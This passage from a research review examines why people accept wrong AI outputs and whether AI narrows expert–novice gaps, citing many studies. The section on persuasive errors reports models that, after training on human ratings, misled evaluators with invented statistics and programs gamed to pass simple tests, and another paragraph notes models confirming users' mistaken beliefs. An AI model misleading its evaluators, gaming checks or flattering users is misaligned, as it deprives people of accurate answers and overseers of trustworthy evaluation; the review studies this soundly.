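The study's design may partly explain why the wrong estimates barely affected the advanced residents. Half of all the estimates were wrong, typically by about 40 percentage points, so a knowledgeable reader had good reason to stop trusting them. In an earlier experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists ten mammograms on which the AI was always right, then 40 more on which they made it wrong 12 times. When the AI was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly, and even very experienced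 ones rated only 45.5% correctly, compared with about 80% for both groups when it was right.

In a larger study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden to classify 21 photographs of children's eardrums as showing a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum or an acute infection. Participants then saw the same photographs again, each with a diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI system, so each group can be compared with its own unaided performance. The researchers had made up these diagnoses, and three of the 21 were wrong.

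| Clinical experience | AI right: alone | AI right: with AI | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64% | 81% | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67% | 83% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |

The most experienced doctors were twice as likely as the students to get the right answer despite wrong advice, mainly because they started with more right answers. The advice lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, 20 percentage points for these doctors and 18 for the students. On these three photographs, the students were right 35% of the time without help, hardly better than the 33% expected from choosing at random among three options, so they had almost no knowledge that could help them reject the AI's advice. The result depends on only three photographs, which were evidently harder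 than the rest.

A professional title doesn't guarantee the relevant expertise. Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online could judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, after everyone had taken a short lesson. Working alone, the tutors were no better than the online group (69.6% right against 71.4%). When an AI showed them a wrong verdict, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online group 75.5%. The tutors may have made fewer of these errors because they were more willing to reject any advice, since they also overrode the AI more often when it was right. Across all versions of the task, the online group was slightly more accurate.

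Real specialists can also lose their advantage when an error lies outside what they know. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) told 105 physicians that an AI system had classified patients with a fictitious disease as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The classification was meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each of 60 patients and immediately saw whether that patient recovered, so they had enough evidence to discover the error.

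Most of the physicians did not use it that way. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others, and afterwards rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment the drug did nothing, and the physicians did not realise it. Members of the public had made the same kind of mistake in an earlier version of the study. Because the disease was invented, the physicians could not check the labels against their medical knowledge. They needed to compare recovery rates with and without the drug in each group, a statistical skill in which they were novices, like most of the people who missed the label leakage in the task about departing employees.

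## Why do people accept wrong outputs?

Lack of knowledge explains why people miss many errors, but not all of them. The marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study missed some flaws that took no technical knowledge to spot. Researchers have suggested several other reasons, some with much better evidence than others.

### An answer is there to take

People almost stop saying "I don't know" when an AI system offers them an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model called Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got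 wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment with 843 people, those in half of the groups also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows the breakdown of their responses, with wrong answers calculated by subtraction.

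| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

If people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, the share of right answers would have stayed at about 28%. It fell to 11%, so some people must have accepted the AI's wrong answer on questions they would have got right without it.

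Payment helped a little. People consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined more often and got more answers right. But based on the figures in the table, someone with AI would still lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for someone without it.

The effect also occurs when people don't choose to ask the AI. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in many search engines. Without payment, people shown the AI's answer declined 1% of the questions and got 7% right, while the group without AI declined 35% and got 27% right.

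In one of the experiments, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 30 in the group without AI and 76 in the group with it. With payment, the averages were 38 and 74.

These ratings suggest that people misjudged the AI's accuracy. Under the payment scheme, it made sense to answer whenever the answer was more likely to be right than wrong, so people with an average confidence of 74 were behaving fairly sensibly, given what they believed. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and their experience with other systems may have given them good reason to expect a right answer. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often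 got the others right.

Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. The experiments also didn't compare AI with a human adviser, so any confident answer might have the same effect. There are reasons to think the effect is stronger with AI. According to an article from Wharton Executive Education (2026), human advisers tend to show when they are unsure, which prompts the listener to question them, whereas an AI system gives few such signs. A web search may also turn up sources that disagree, while a chatbot usually gives one answer.

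### The output looks finished

People may ask fewer questions about a tidy document or a working program simply because it looks complete. The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (February 2026), which looked for 11 kinds of behaviour in 9,830 conversations with Claude. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

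In these conversations, users were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5 points) and provide examples (13.4 points). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or question the model's reasoning (3.1 points).

People put more effort into the request and less, at least visibly, into judging the result. Anthropic suggests that users may assume work is finished because it looks finished. But it also suggests that some users may have less to check, since someone designing a web page may care more about how it looks than about facts. Or users may check the work outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

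The second of these seems quite likely for programs, because running one is the obvious way to test it. It is less convincing for missing context, since a user who discovers a gap will often go back and ask the AI to fill it. The sample also included only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out anyone who took the first document and never came back. These may be the people who checked least.

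According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), people tend to monitor their own thinking more closely when a task feels difficult. An instant, fluent answer removes that feeling, so they accept it without checking, and the review says novices are especially prone to this. This could plausibly explain why people accept wrong outputs, but Anthropic's data can't confirm it, because the company compared conversations about different tasks and did not vary how polished the output was.

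### People misjudge how well they have done

Overconfidence may also lead people to stop checking too early. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each problem.

Participants got 13.0 problems right on average but thought they had got 16.5. Their confidence in individual answers was only slightly higher when they were right (82 out of 100) than when they were wrong (77). Using confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence didn't help to tell them apart at all.

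A second experiment with 452 people suggests that the AI did not cause this overconfidence. It included a group without AI and promised participants a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores. People with AI scored 13.3 and estimated 17.1, while people without it scored 9.7 and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated themselves by nearly four points, despite the bonus.

Both groups underestimated their mistakes by about four, but this was a larger share of the total for people with AI. People without AI made about 10.3 mistakes and thought they had made 6.4, or 62% of the true number. People with AI made 6.7 and thought they had made 2.9, or 43%. AI reduced the number of mistakes, but users were less aware of the ones that remained.

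The evidence is mixed on whether novices overestimate themselves more than others when they use AI. In many tests without AI, the people with the lowest scores overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of their first experiment and concluded that the effect vanished with AI. Koch (2026) reviews a wider set of studies in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* and similarly argues that AI flattens the usual relation between competence and confidence. But a simpler comparison of scores in Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment shows that the weakest performers still overestimated themselves more than the strongest, although both groups were too confident. The lowest-scoring group got 10.8 right and estimated 15.3, while the highest-scoring group got 16 right and estimated 17.7.

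People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly scored no better and overestimated their scores slightly more. These ratings may partly reflect a general tendency to rate oneself highly.

People in the coding experiment also seemed overconfident in this way, since they were highly confident about most of the defects they missed. So did the professionals who believed they had been more involved than they were. None of these studies shows directly that misplaced confidence caused people to miss errors. That explanation is plausible because people have little reason to recheck an answer they feel sure of, but confirming it would require an experiment that changed only people's confidence.

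### Some errors are persuasive

Whether people accept a wrong answer also depends on the answer itself. Two equally wrong answers can differ greatly in how convincing they are, and training a model on human ratings may favour the more convincing one. Wen and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge a model's outputs from before and after such training.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

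For the story questions, the researchers trained the model in two ways, one using a reward model built for this task and the other using a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. The table shows how often evaluators approved a wrong output.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
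| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate after training, and the evaluators didn't put in less effort. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the story questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, up from 540).

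After training, the model's wrong outputs were harder to spot. Before training, its arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which showed evaluators that something was wrong. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Wrong programs had usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests.

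In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model got better at passing simple tests but not at writing correct programs. A user who tries one or two ordinary examples is relying on the same kind of check.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) later found serious problems with the training. The code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model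 and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. The original code had also shortened roughly a third of the programming problems.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the task-specific or programming training, or any of the human evaluations, so their criticism mostly does not affect the finding that people approved more wrong answers when the arguments for them were better. It does cast doubt on whether ordinary training would produce a model that makes such arguments, and on how large the effect would be. The time limit also matters because the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the argument. Many people who ask an AI to summarise a long report have to rely on its output in much the same way.

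People may also accept a wrong answer because it agrees with what they already think. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis of Anthropic's rating data, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. A model trained on such ratings may confirm a novice's mistaken assumption, and its agreement then looks to the novice like further evidence.

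People relied too much on machines long before chatbots existed. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it includes following an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which Marcoccia and colleagues discuss, describes how people check an automated aid less as they come to trust it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for accuracy, much as payment made people in the film experiments more careful. But trust usually grows because the machine has often been right, so checking it less may be reasonable.

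### Skipping a check can be the right decision

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles in which the intuitive answer tends to be wrong. They could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

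PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people in the first experiment got about 46% of the puzzles right on their own. With access to the assistant, they got 71% right when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong. Despite the drop when it was wrong, these rates imply that access would raise overall accuracy if the assistant were right on more than 37.5% of puzzles. People would average 51% if it were right on half of them and 67% if it were right on 90%, even if they never got better at catching its errors.

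Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because a sufficiently good system could give better results than the person would (quoted in *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs*, 2026). But in their puzzles every mistake counts equally, while in real work one bad mistake can outweigh many small gains.

A simple rule takes this into account. A check is worth making when

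(chance of an error) × (chance that the check finds it) × (loss if it gets through) > cost of the check

Suppose an AI system prepares a spreadsheet of the holiday pay a company owes its staff. There is a 10% chance that it contains a mistake, which would cost the company £2,000. Checking the formulas takes an hour, worth £40. A payroll accountant who checked them would find the mistake 80% of the time, and a new office manager 10% of the time.

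- For the accountant, the check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × £2,000 = £160. That is more than £40, so it pays.
- For the office manager, it saves an average of 0.10 × 0.10 × £2,000 = £20. That is less than £40, so it doesn't.

The manager who skips this check isn't being lazy, but the expected loss from the spreadsheet is still £200, so another check may be worthwhile. The manager could spend ten minutes, worth about £7, comparing one employee's figure with last year's payslip. If that finds the mistake one time in five, it saves £40 on average. Paying the accountant £100 to go through the formulas would also be worth it.

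The rule leaves out the harm that checking can do. If the manager wrongly "corrects" a sound spreadsheet 5% of the time, and each such change also costs £2,000, checking adds an expected loss of 0.90 × 0.05 × £2,000 = £90. So a novice who checks carefully and acts on the result can make things worse.

Better AI systems also make checking less worthwhile. If the chance of a mistake falls from 10% to 1%, the accountant's check saves only £16 on average, which is less than it costs. It then makes sense for the expert to stop checking too, and the few remaining mistakes get through.

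This explains some of what the people in the experiments did, since payment for accuracy raised the cost of an error and made them rely on the AI less. But the rule works only if people can roughly estimate the numbers in it, and the studies of self-assessment suggest that they underestimate the chance of an error. Someone who never checks also gets little information that would correct this estimate. And the person who decides whether to check may not be the one who loses money from a mistake, as when an error makes the employees' holiday pay too low.

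People don't seem to make this sort of calculation very deliberately. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that they would use AI on 33% of tasks but used it on 47%. On the easy versions of the tasks, they predicted 20% and used it on 38%, although the researchers found no evidence that it saved time or effort. If people don't notice how often they use AI, they probably don't weigh up whether to check each output.

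### People also reject outputs that are right

Too much trust in AI may not fully explain why people accept wrong outputs. Older research on advice found that people usually give it too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view when they would do better to move further. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) reports a recent study in which people also made less use of good advice than they could have.

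Overconfidence can also contribute to this. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested whether people who overestimate their own performance rely too little on AI, trusting their own answers when the system's are better. Some of the people who took the law school test with ChatGPT fit that description. Of the 246 participants in the first experiment, 53 said they had worked out their own answers and used ChatGPT only to verify them. They scored an average of 10.5 but believed they had got 16 right. The 145 who relied on ChatGPT heavily averaged 13.0, and ChatGPT alone scored 13.7.

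Their approach lowered their scores on this task, although it sounds like good practice. They chose it themselves, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their scores. But ChatGPT was better at these problems than most people, and rejecting its answer was more often a mistake than a successful correction.

Whether people accept too much or too little AI advice may depend largely on when they see it. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people answered first and then leaned towards rejecting the AI's advice, with a response bias of about 0.6. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people could consult the AI before answering. Those who opened the chat followed right advice more than 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time, which is a response bias of about 1.1 towards accepting advice. Both groups were about equally able to tell right advice from wrong,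 with a d′ of about 0.4.

The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differed. Also, the people who opened the chat had chosen to ask for help, and would sometimes have reached the same answer without it. But if the contrast holds, making people more suspicious of AI would lead them to reject more of its correct work as well as more of its errors, unless they became better at telling the two apart.

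## Does AI narrow the gap between experts and non-experts?

Judging whether AI output is correct usually takes some knowledge of the task, which favours experts. But an AI system also supplies knowledge that experts already have and novices lack, so novices have more to gain from it. Some studies have found that the gap narrows, others that it persists, and a few that it widens. Many of these results are compatible, because a gap can narrow substantially without closing.

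### Evidence that the gap narrows

The best-known evidence comes from a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of 5,172 customer support agents whose company was introducing an AI assistant. According to the summary by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), the assistant helped agents resolve 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30–34% more, while the most experienced barely improved. The assistant seems to have passed on some of the best agents' habits. An early version of the study found that less skilled agents began to communicate more like skilled ones, according to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023).

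In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. They randomly gave some customer service agents an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions, which the agents could use, change or ignore. On average, chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Agents with low ratings before the experiment gained the most.

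The top fifth of agents got worse, with lower ratings and more customers coming back. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and when top performers used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well. The gap in ratings therefore narrowed because the bottom agents improved and the top agents got worse, and only the improvement helped customers.

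Both studies compared people in the same job, and employers tend to hire people with similar abilities. Cruces and colleagues wanted a wider range, so they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina. Some had completed more than half of a post-secondary program, and others had not. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to find the cause in a short report and reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

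The table shows average scores in standard deviations, with the less educated group's unaided average set at zero.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |

The assistant reduced the gap by about three quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it. The true effect may be somewhat larger, since about 13% of the people who weren't supposed to have AI appear to have used it.

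The task suited the assistant. It required no industry-specific knowledge, and the researchers had already loaded the report into the assistant, so participants didn't have to work out which facts to supply. A third of the score was for writing, which the assistant could do by itself. Even so, more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts, which may partly explain why they stayed slightly ahead.

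Participants then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant. Less educated people who had used it scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than less educated people who hadn't, so they had kept a little of what they gained. But they scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than more educated people who had also used it. The best follow-up scores came from people who had used the AI heavily and worked hard on the task themselves. People chose how hard to work, so the effort may not have caused the higher scores.

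### What 400,000 coding sessions show

Anthropic's study of Claude Code offers evidence both that AI narrows the gap and that it does not, depending on whether one sorts users by occupation or by expertise. Under its strictest measure, verified success, a model reading the transcript must judge that the user achieved their goal, and there must be at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests, code saved to the project or explicit confirmation from the user.

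In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The two groups reached at least partial success at almost the same rate (89% and 88%). The ten largest occupation groups were all within seven percentage points of the software workers, and managers did slightly better than the software workers. Between October 2025 and April 2026, success rates rose in both groups and the five-point gap stayed about the same.

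Sorting the same users by how well they seemed to know the task gives a much larger difference. Anthropic's model rated their knowledge of the task on five levels, from novice to expert. The figures below compare sessions from the same month that had the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, and whose users were in the same broad occupation group.

| Outcome | Novices | Users with higher ratings |
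|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

"Trouble" here means clear evidence that something went wrong, such as a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. Experts ran into trouble less often, and when they did, their tasks were worth about twice as much as those of novices who ran into trouble. Anthropic thinks this difference may explain part of the gap in recovery. It could equally hide some of the gap, since harder problems would probably lower the experts' success rate.

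Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert prompt. Much of this gap reflects the kind of work they were doing. After Anthropic adjusted for that and for the model used, each step up the expertise scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output, or about 40% more actions and 60% more output over the four steps from novice to expert. More output per prompt is not purely a benefit, because someone has to check it.

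Sorting users by subject knowledge probably gives a different answer from sorting them by software background because users made most of the planning decisions, and knowing the subject helps with planning. A software background helps most with execution, and the agent made most of those decisions.

### Knowledge distance

An experiment at IG Group, a UK-based financial trading company, tested how far people can move from their own field with AI's help. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, had three groups of employees do the work of one of them, which was to plan and write articles for the company's website:

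- **Web analysts**, who wrote such articles regularly.
- **Marketing specialists**, who worked in a related area but did not write articles.
- **Technology specialists**, meaning software developers and data scientists, who had no background in marketing or writing.

The researchers randomly gave some people in each group access to IG's own AI tool. Rand's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (2026) gives the group sizes, and Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives most of the scores, on a scale from 1 to 5.

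| Group | People | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 26 | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 40 | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

AI removed the gap on outlines. Marketing and technology specialists scored about 0.8 points below the web analysts without AI, and all three groups scored about the same with it. On articles, marketing specialists with AI matched the analysts, but technology specialists scored about 13% lower. AI hardly improved the technology specialists' articles, which scored 3.42 without it and, with it, 3.42 according to Rand or 3.38 according to Harvard Business Review.

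Across all groups, AI cut the time spent outlining from 63 minutes to 23, and the time spent writing from 87 minutes to 22. A technologist could use it to produce an article much faster, though the article would be as mediocre as one written without AI. That may still be useful if someone else is going to edit it.

Vendraminelli and colleagues explain the results by knowledge distance, which is how far the knowledge used in a person's occupation is from the knowledge the task requires. At some distance, people reach what the researchers call a "GenAI wall", where AI can do little more to close the gap. That distance also depends on the task. An outline follows a template, and an outsider can usually tell whether a proposed topic makes sense. An article involves many small choices about tone and emphasis, which are harder to judge for someone who hasn't learned what such articles are for.

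In Candelon and Bojinov (2026), *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, one of the researchers describes technologists making the AI's drafts worse by cutting articles below the best length for search engines and removing the lines inviting readers to act, which they thought unnecessary. One data scientist admitted in an interview to having "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" But according to Harvard Business Review, many technologists just copied and pasted the AI's suggestions. People who edit a good draft badly need different help from people who accept a weak one untouched. Scoring the AI's unedited drafts would show which problem mattered more.

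Candelon and Bojinov add that the technologists were very capable with AI tools, so skill in using AI apparently did not make up for the missing domain expertise. The marketing specialists, by contrast, had little practice in writing articles but knew what a good one looked like, and the tool compensated for their inexperience.

The experiment is small for such a broad idea. Only some of the 12 web analysts used AI, so their average depends on a handful of people, and a modest difference between them and the marketers could easily have gone unnoticed. Developers and marketers also differ in more than their distance from the task. Developers may write less or care less about a marketing article. The scores also reflected the company's own idea of a good article, and some readers may prefer the short, direct writing that the technologists favored.

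### A class of 36 students

People often read the classroom study by Ma and colleagues as evidence that AI leaves the gap between experts and non-experts in place. In the study, students from fields including finance, journalism, physics and computer science used Google's Gemini to analyse a set of video game data. Over a semester, they did four homework assignments, from cleaning the data to presenting the results.

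Grades were about six points higher for each additional point of self-rated technical expertise, but with so few students, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 12 points. Neither communication skills nor familiarity with AI predicted grades. Most students rated their communication skills highly, however, so it is hard to tell whether those skills mattered.

In logs from 28 of the students, the more expert students and the novices used AI about equally often, in roughly 36% of the steps in their work. But when they used it to write or edit code, experts succeeded 90% of the time and novices 79%. Twice as many of the experts' prompts gave clear instructions, supplied context or split up the task. Experts were also more likely to ask for a plan or an improvement before anything had gone wrong, whereas novices mostly turned to AI when they were stuck.

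One recurring error shows the difference. Gemini could not see the data's column names, so it guessed them, and the code failed. An expert who got this error looked at the data, found that the column was called "#total_players" and copied that name into the code. A novice told Gemini not to use columns that don't exist and pasted in the error message. The same error came back, and the novice gave up after several more attempts. The novice had correctly diagnosed the problem but didn't realise that Gemini lacked the information to fix it.

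That is partly a gap in AI-use skill, since it depends on knowing what information the tool has access to. Students' ratings of their own familiarity with AI may have been a poor measure of this skill. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) measured it more directly in a randomised experiment where people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. The gains from AI depended on how well people could draw out, filter and verify the model's answers, not on their prior knowledge or university grades. People who were good at this gained a lot, while those who were poor at it gained little or even did worse.

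The classroom study measured something different, so its results do not necessarily conflict with this finding. Frequent use of AI does not make someone good at checking its output. Anand and Idan's measure, however, includes verification, which in most work depends on knowing the subject. The subject in their study was new to the participants, so differences in prior knowledge may have been too small to matter much.

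Ma and colleagues also studied what changed after the instructor spent 90 minutes demonstrating how to clean data with Gemini. They had a model label each point in the logs where AI could have helped, and counted how often students took the opportunity. This rate rose by an average of 30% for writing better prompts. Students also got further through each piece of work before getting stuck. But they still took fewer than half of their opportunities to have the AI explain code, explain an error or criticise a result.

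Those figures are only a rough guide. Every student saw the demonstration just as the time they had rose from 15 minutes per task to two weeks per assignment, so the extra time may account for much of the improvement. When a researcher checked a sample of the model's labels, 75% were right. Even after the demonstration, many students still assumed that Gemini could see their data, although the instructor had explicitly shown that it needed to be given context.

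On the first day, students did 15-minute tasks, with half the work done using AI and half without. Experts did significantly better than novices when they worked without AI, but not when they worked with it. So in the same class, AI appeared to narrow the gap on short tasks, while expertise still predicted grades on long ones. A non-significant difference in a small class doesn't prove that the groups were equal, but these results suggest that studies finding a narrower gap and studies finding that expertise still matters can both be right.

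### Why the studies disagree

The studies define experts in different ways, and only some of them measured how people performed without AI.

| Study | Who counts as more expert | Compared with no AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More skilled or experienced support agents | Yes | Gap narrowed |
| Ni and colleagues | Agents with higher past ratings | Yes | Gap in ratings narrowed, partly because top agents got worse |
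| Cruces and colleagues | People with more education | Yes | Gap fell by three quarters |
| Vendraminelli and colleagues | People whose occupation is closer to the task | Yes | Gap closed for outlines, and remained for distant outsiders' articles |
| Anthropic, by occupation | Software workers | No | Small gap |
| Anthropic, by rated expertise | Users who seem to know the task | No | Large gap below intermediate level |
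| Ma and colleagues, homework | Students with higher self-rated technical expertise | No | Gap remained |

Without that comparison, a study can show that expertise still matters when people use AI, but not whether it matters less than before. The homework grades might have differed by twice as much if nobody had used Gemini. Similarly, the five-point difference between occupations in Anthropic's data would almost certainly have been much larger without a coding agent, because many of the lawyers and salespeople in the sample would presumably have written no working code at all. They had chosen to use a coding tool, however, so they probably aren't typical of their professions.

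Being a novice also means something different in each study. A new support agent lacks experience in the job the company hired them to do, while a data scientist writing a marketing article is working outside their field. People with less education may know a great deal about running a café. AI is unlikely to help all of them equally.

How much the tool leaves to the user probably matters more than either of these. The support assistants diagnosed the problem and offered a solution, so agents hardly had to break down the task or write a prompt. In the Argentine experiment, the boss's email set out the questions and the assistant already had the report. By contrast, students doing two weeks of homework had to decide which questions to investigate with the data, and the technologists at IG had to decide what made a good article. Cruces and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Kenyan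 entrepreneurs received business advice from an AI. The advice had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but businesses that were already doing well gained and those doing badly lost. The entrepreneurs had to work out the right question themselves and act on the answer.

Some of the remaining gap may reflect older tools, since the IG experiment took place in 2024 and the course in spring 2025. An agent that can open the data and read the column names would spare today's novices the error that caused those students to fail, but they would still have to work out which questions about the data are worth asking.

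### The trouble with judging success from a transcript

Anthropic found a large gap in success between users rated more and less expert, but the same model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two ratings are not independent. This problem mostly doesn't affect the gap by occupation.

Some of the difference between 15% and 33% likely comes from the method, though nobody knows how much. The same event in a session can affect both a user's expertise rating and their measured success. Suppose two people who know equally little ask for the same script, but only one asks the agent to run tests, which pass. That user looks more expert, because the rating takes account of what people ask the agent to verify, and more successful, because passing tests count as evidence of success. In a session that goes badly, the agent may have to correct the user repeatedly, which would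 also lower the user's rating. Comparing similar tasks, as Anthropic did, doesn't remove this link.

Both comparisons can also count a defective script as a verified success, because a script with a silent defect can pass its tests and satisfy its user. If novices miss more of these defects than experts do, their true success rate is further behind that of experts than the results suggest.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Take 1,000 code-producing sessions by software workers, with 340 verified successes, and 1,000 by other people, with 290. Suppose the agent introduced a silent defect in 20% of these successes, and that software workers found and fixed half of their defects while other people found and fixed a tenth of theirs.

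- Software workers: 68 defects, of which 34 remain, leaving 306 sound results.
- Other people: 58 defects, of which about 52 remain, leaving 238 sound results.

The gap grows from 5 percentage points to nearly 7. If half of the apparent successes had started with a silent defect, it would be almost 10 points. So silent defects would have to be quite common to overturn the finding that other occupations come close to software workers. Even in the 20% case, though, about 18% of the other group's apparent successes would be faulty, compared with 10% of the software workers', and neither group would know which ones.

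Customer ratings have the same weakness. At Alibaba, customers were happier on average with the AI-assisted service, but it solved their problems no more often. Researchers who measured only ratings would have concluded that the assistant improved the service in every respect.

### Is competence enough?

Anthropic concludes that the gains come mostly "from competence, not mastery": a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit. Its figures fit this well. If intermediate users are at the bottom of the 28–33% range and experts at the top, the step from novice to intermediate accounts for 13 of the 18 points, or about 70%. That same step accounts for nearly all of the gain in partial success, although there is little room to improve above 91%.

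The IG experiment supports the same conclusion. Marketing specialists had a general understanding of the articles but no experience writing them, and with AI they did as well as the people who wrote them for a living. In customer support, too, the most experienced agents gained the least. AI seems able to replace much of the practice that separates a competent person from an excellent one, provided the person can already judge the result.

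The conclusion is less secure for errors that are hard to see. Verified success depends on signs that appear in the session, and a defect that only a specialist would notice leaves none. Mastery ought to help most with such defects. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where the researchers knew about every defect, the share fixed rose almost as much from intermediate to advanced programmers as from beginner to intermediate ones, though the experiment included few beginners or advanced programmers. Experienced people may also gain more in the amount of work they get done. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the productivity gains from AI went mainly to experienced developers, with little sign of a benefit for those early in their careers.

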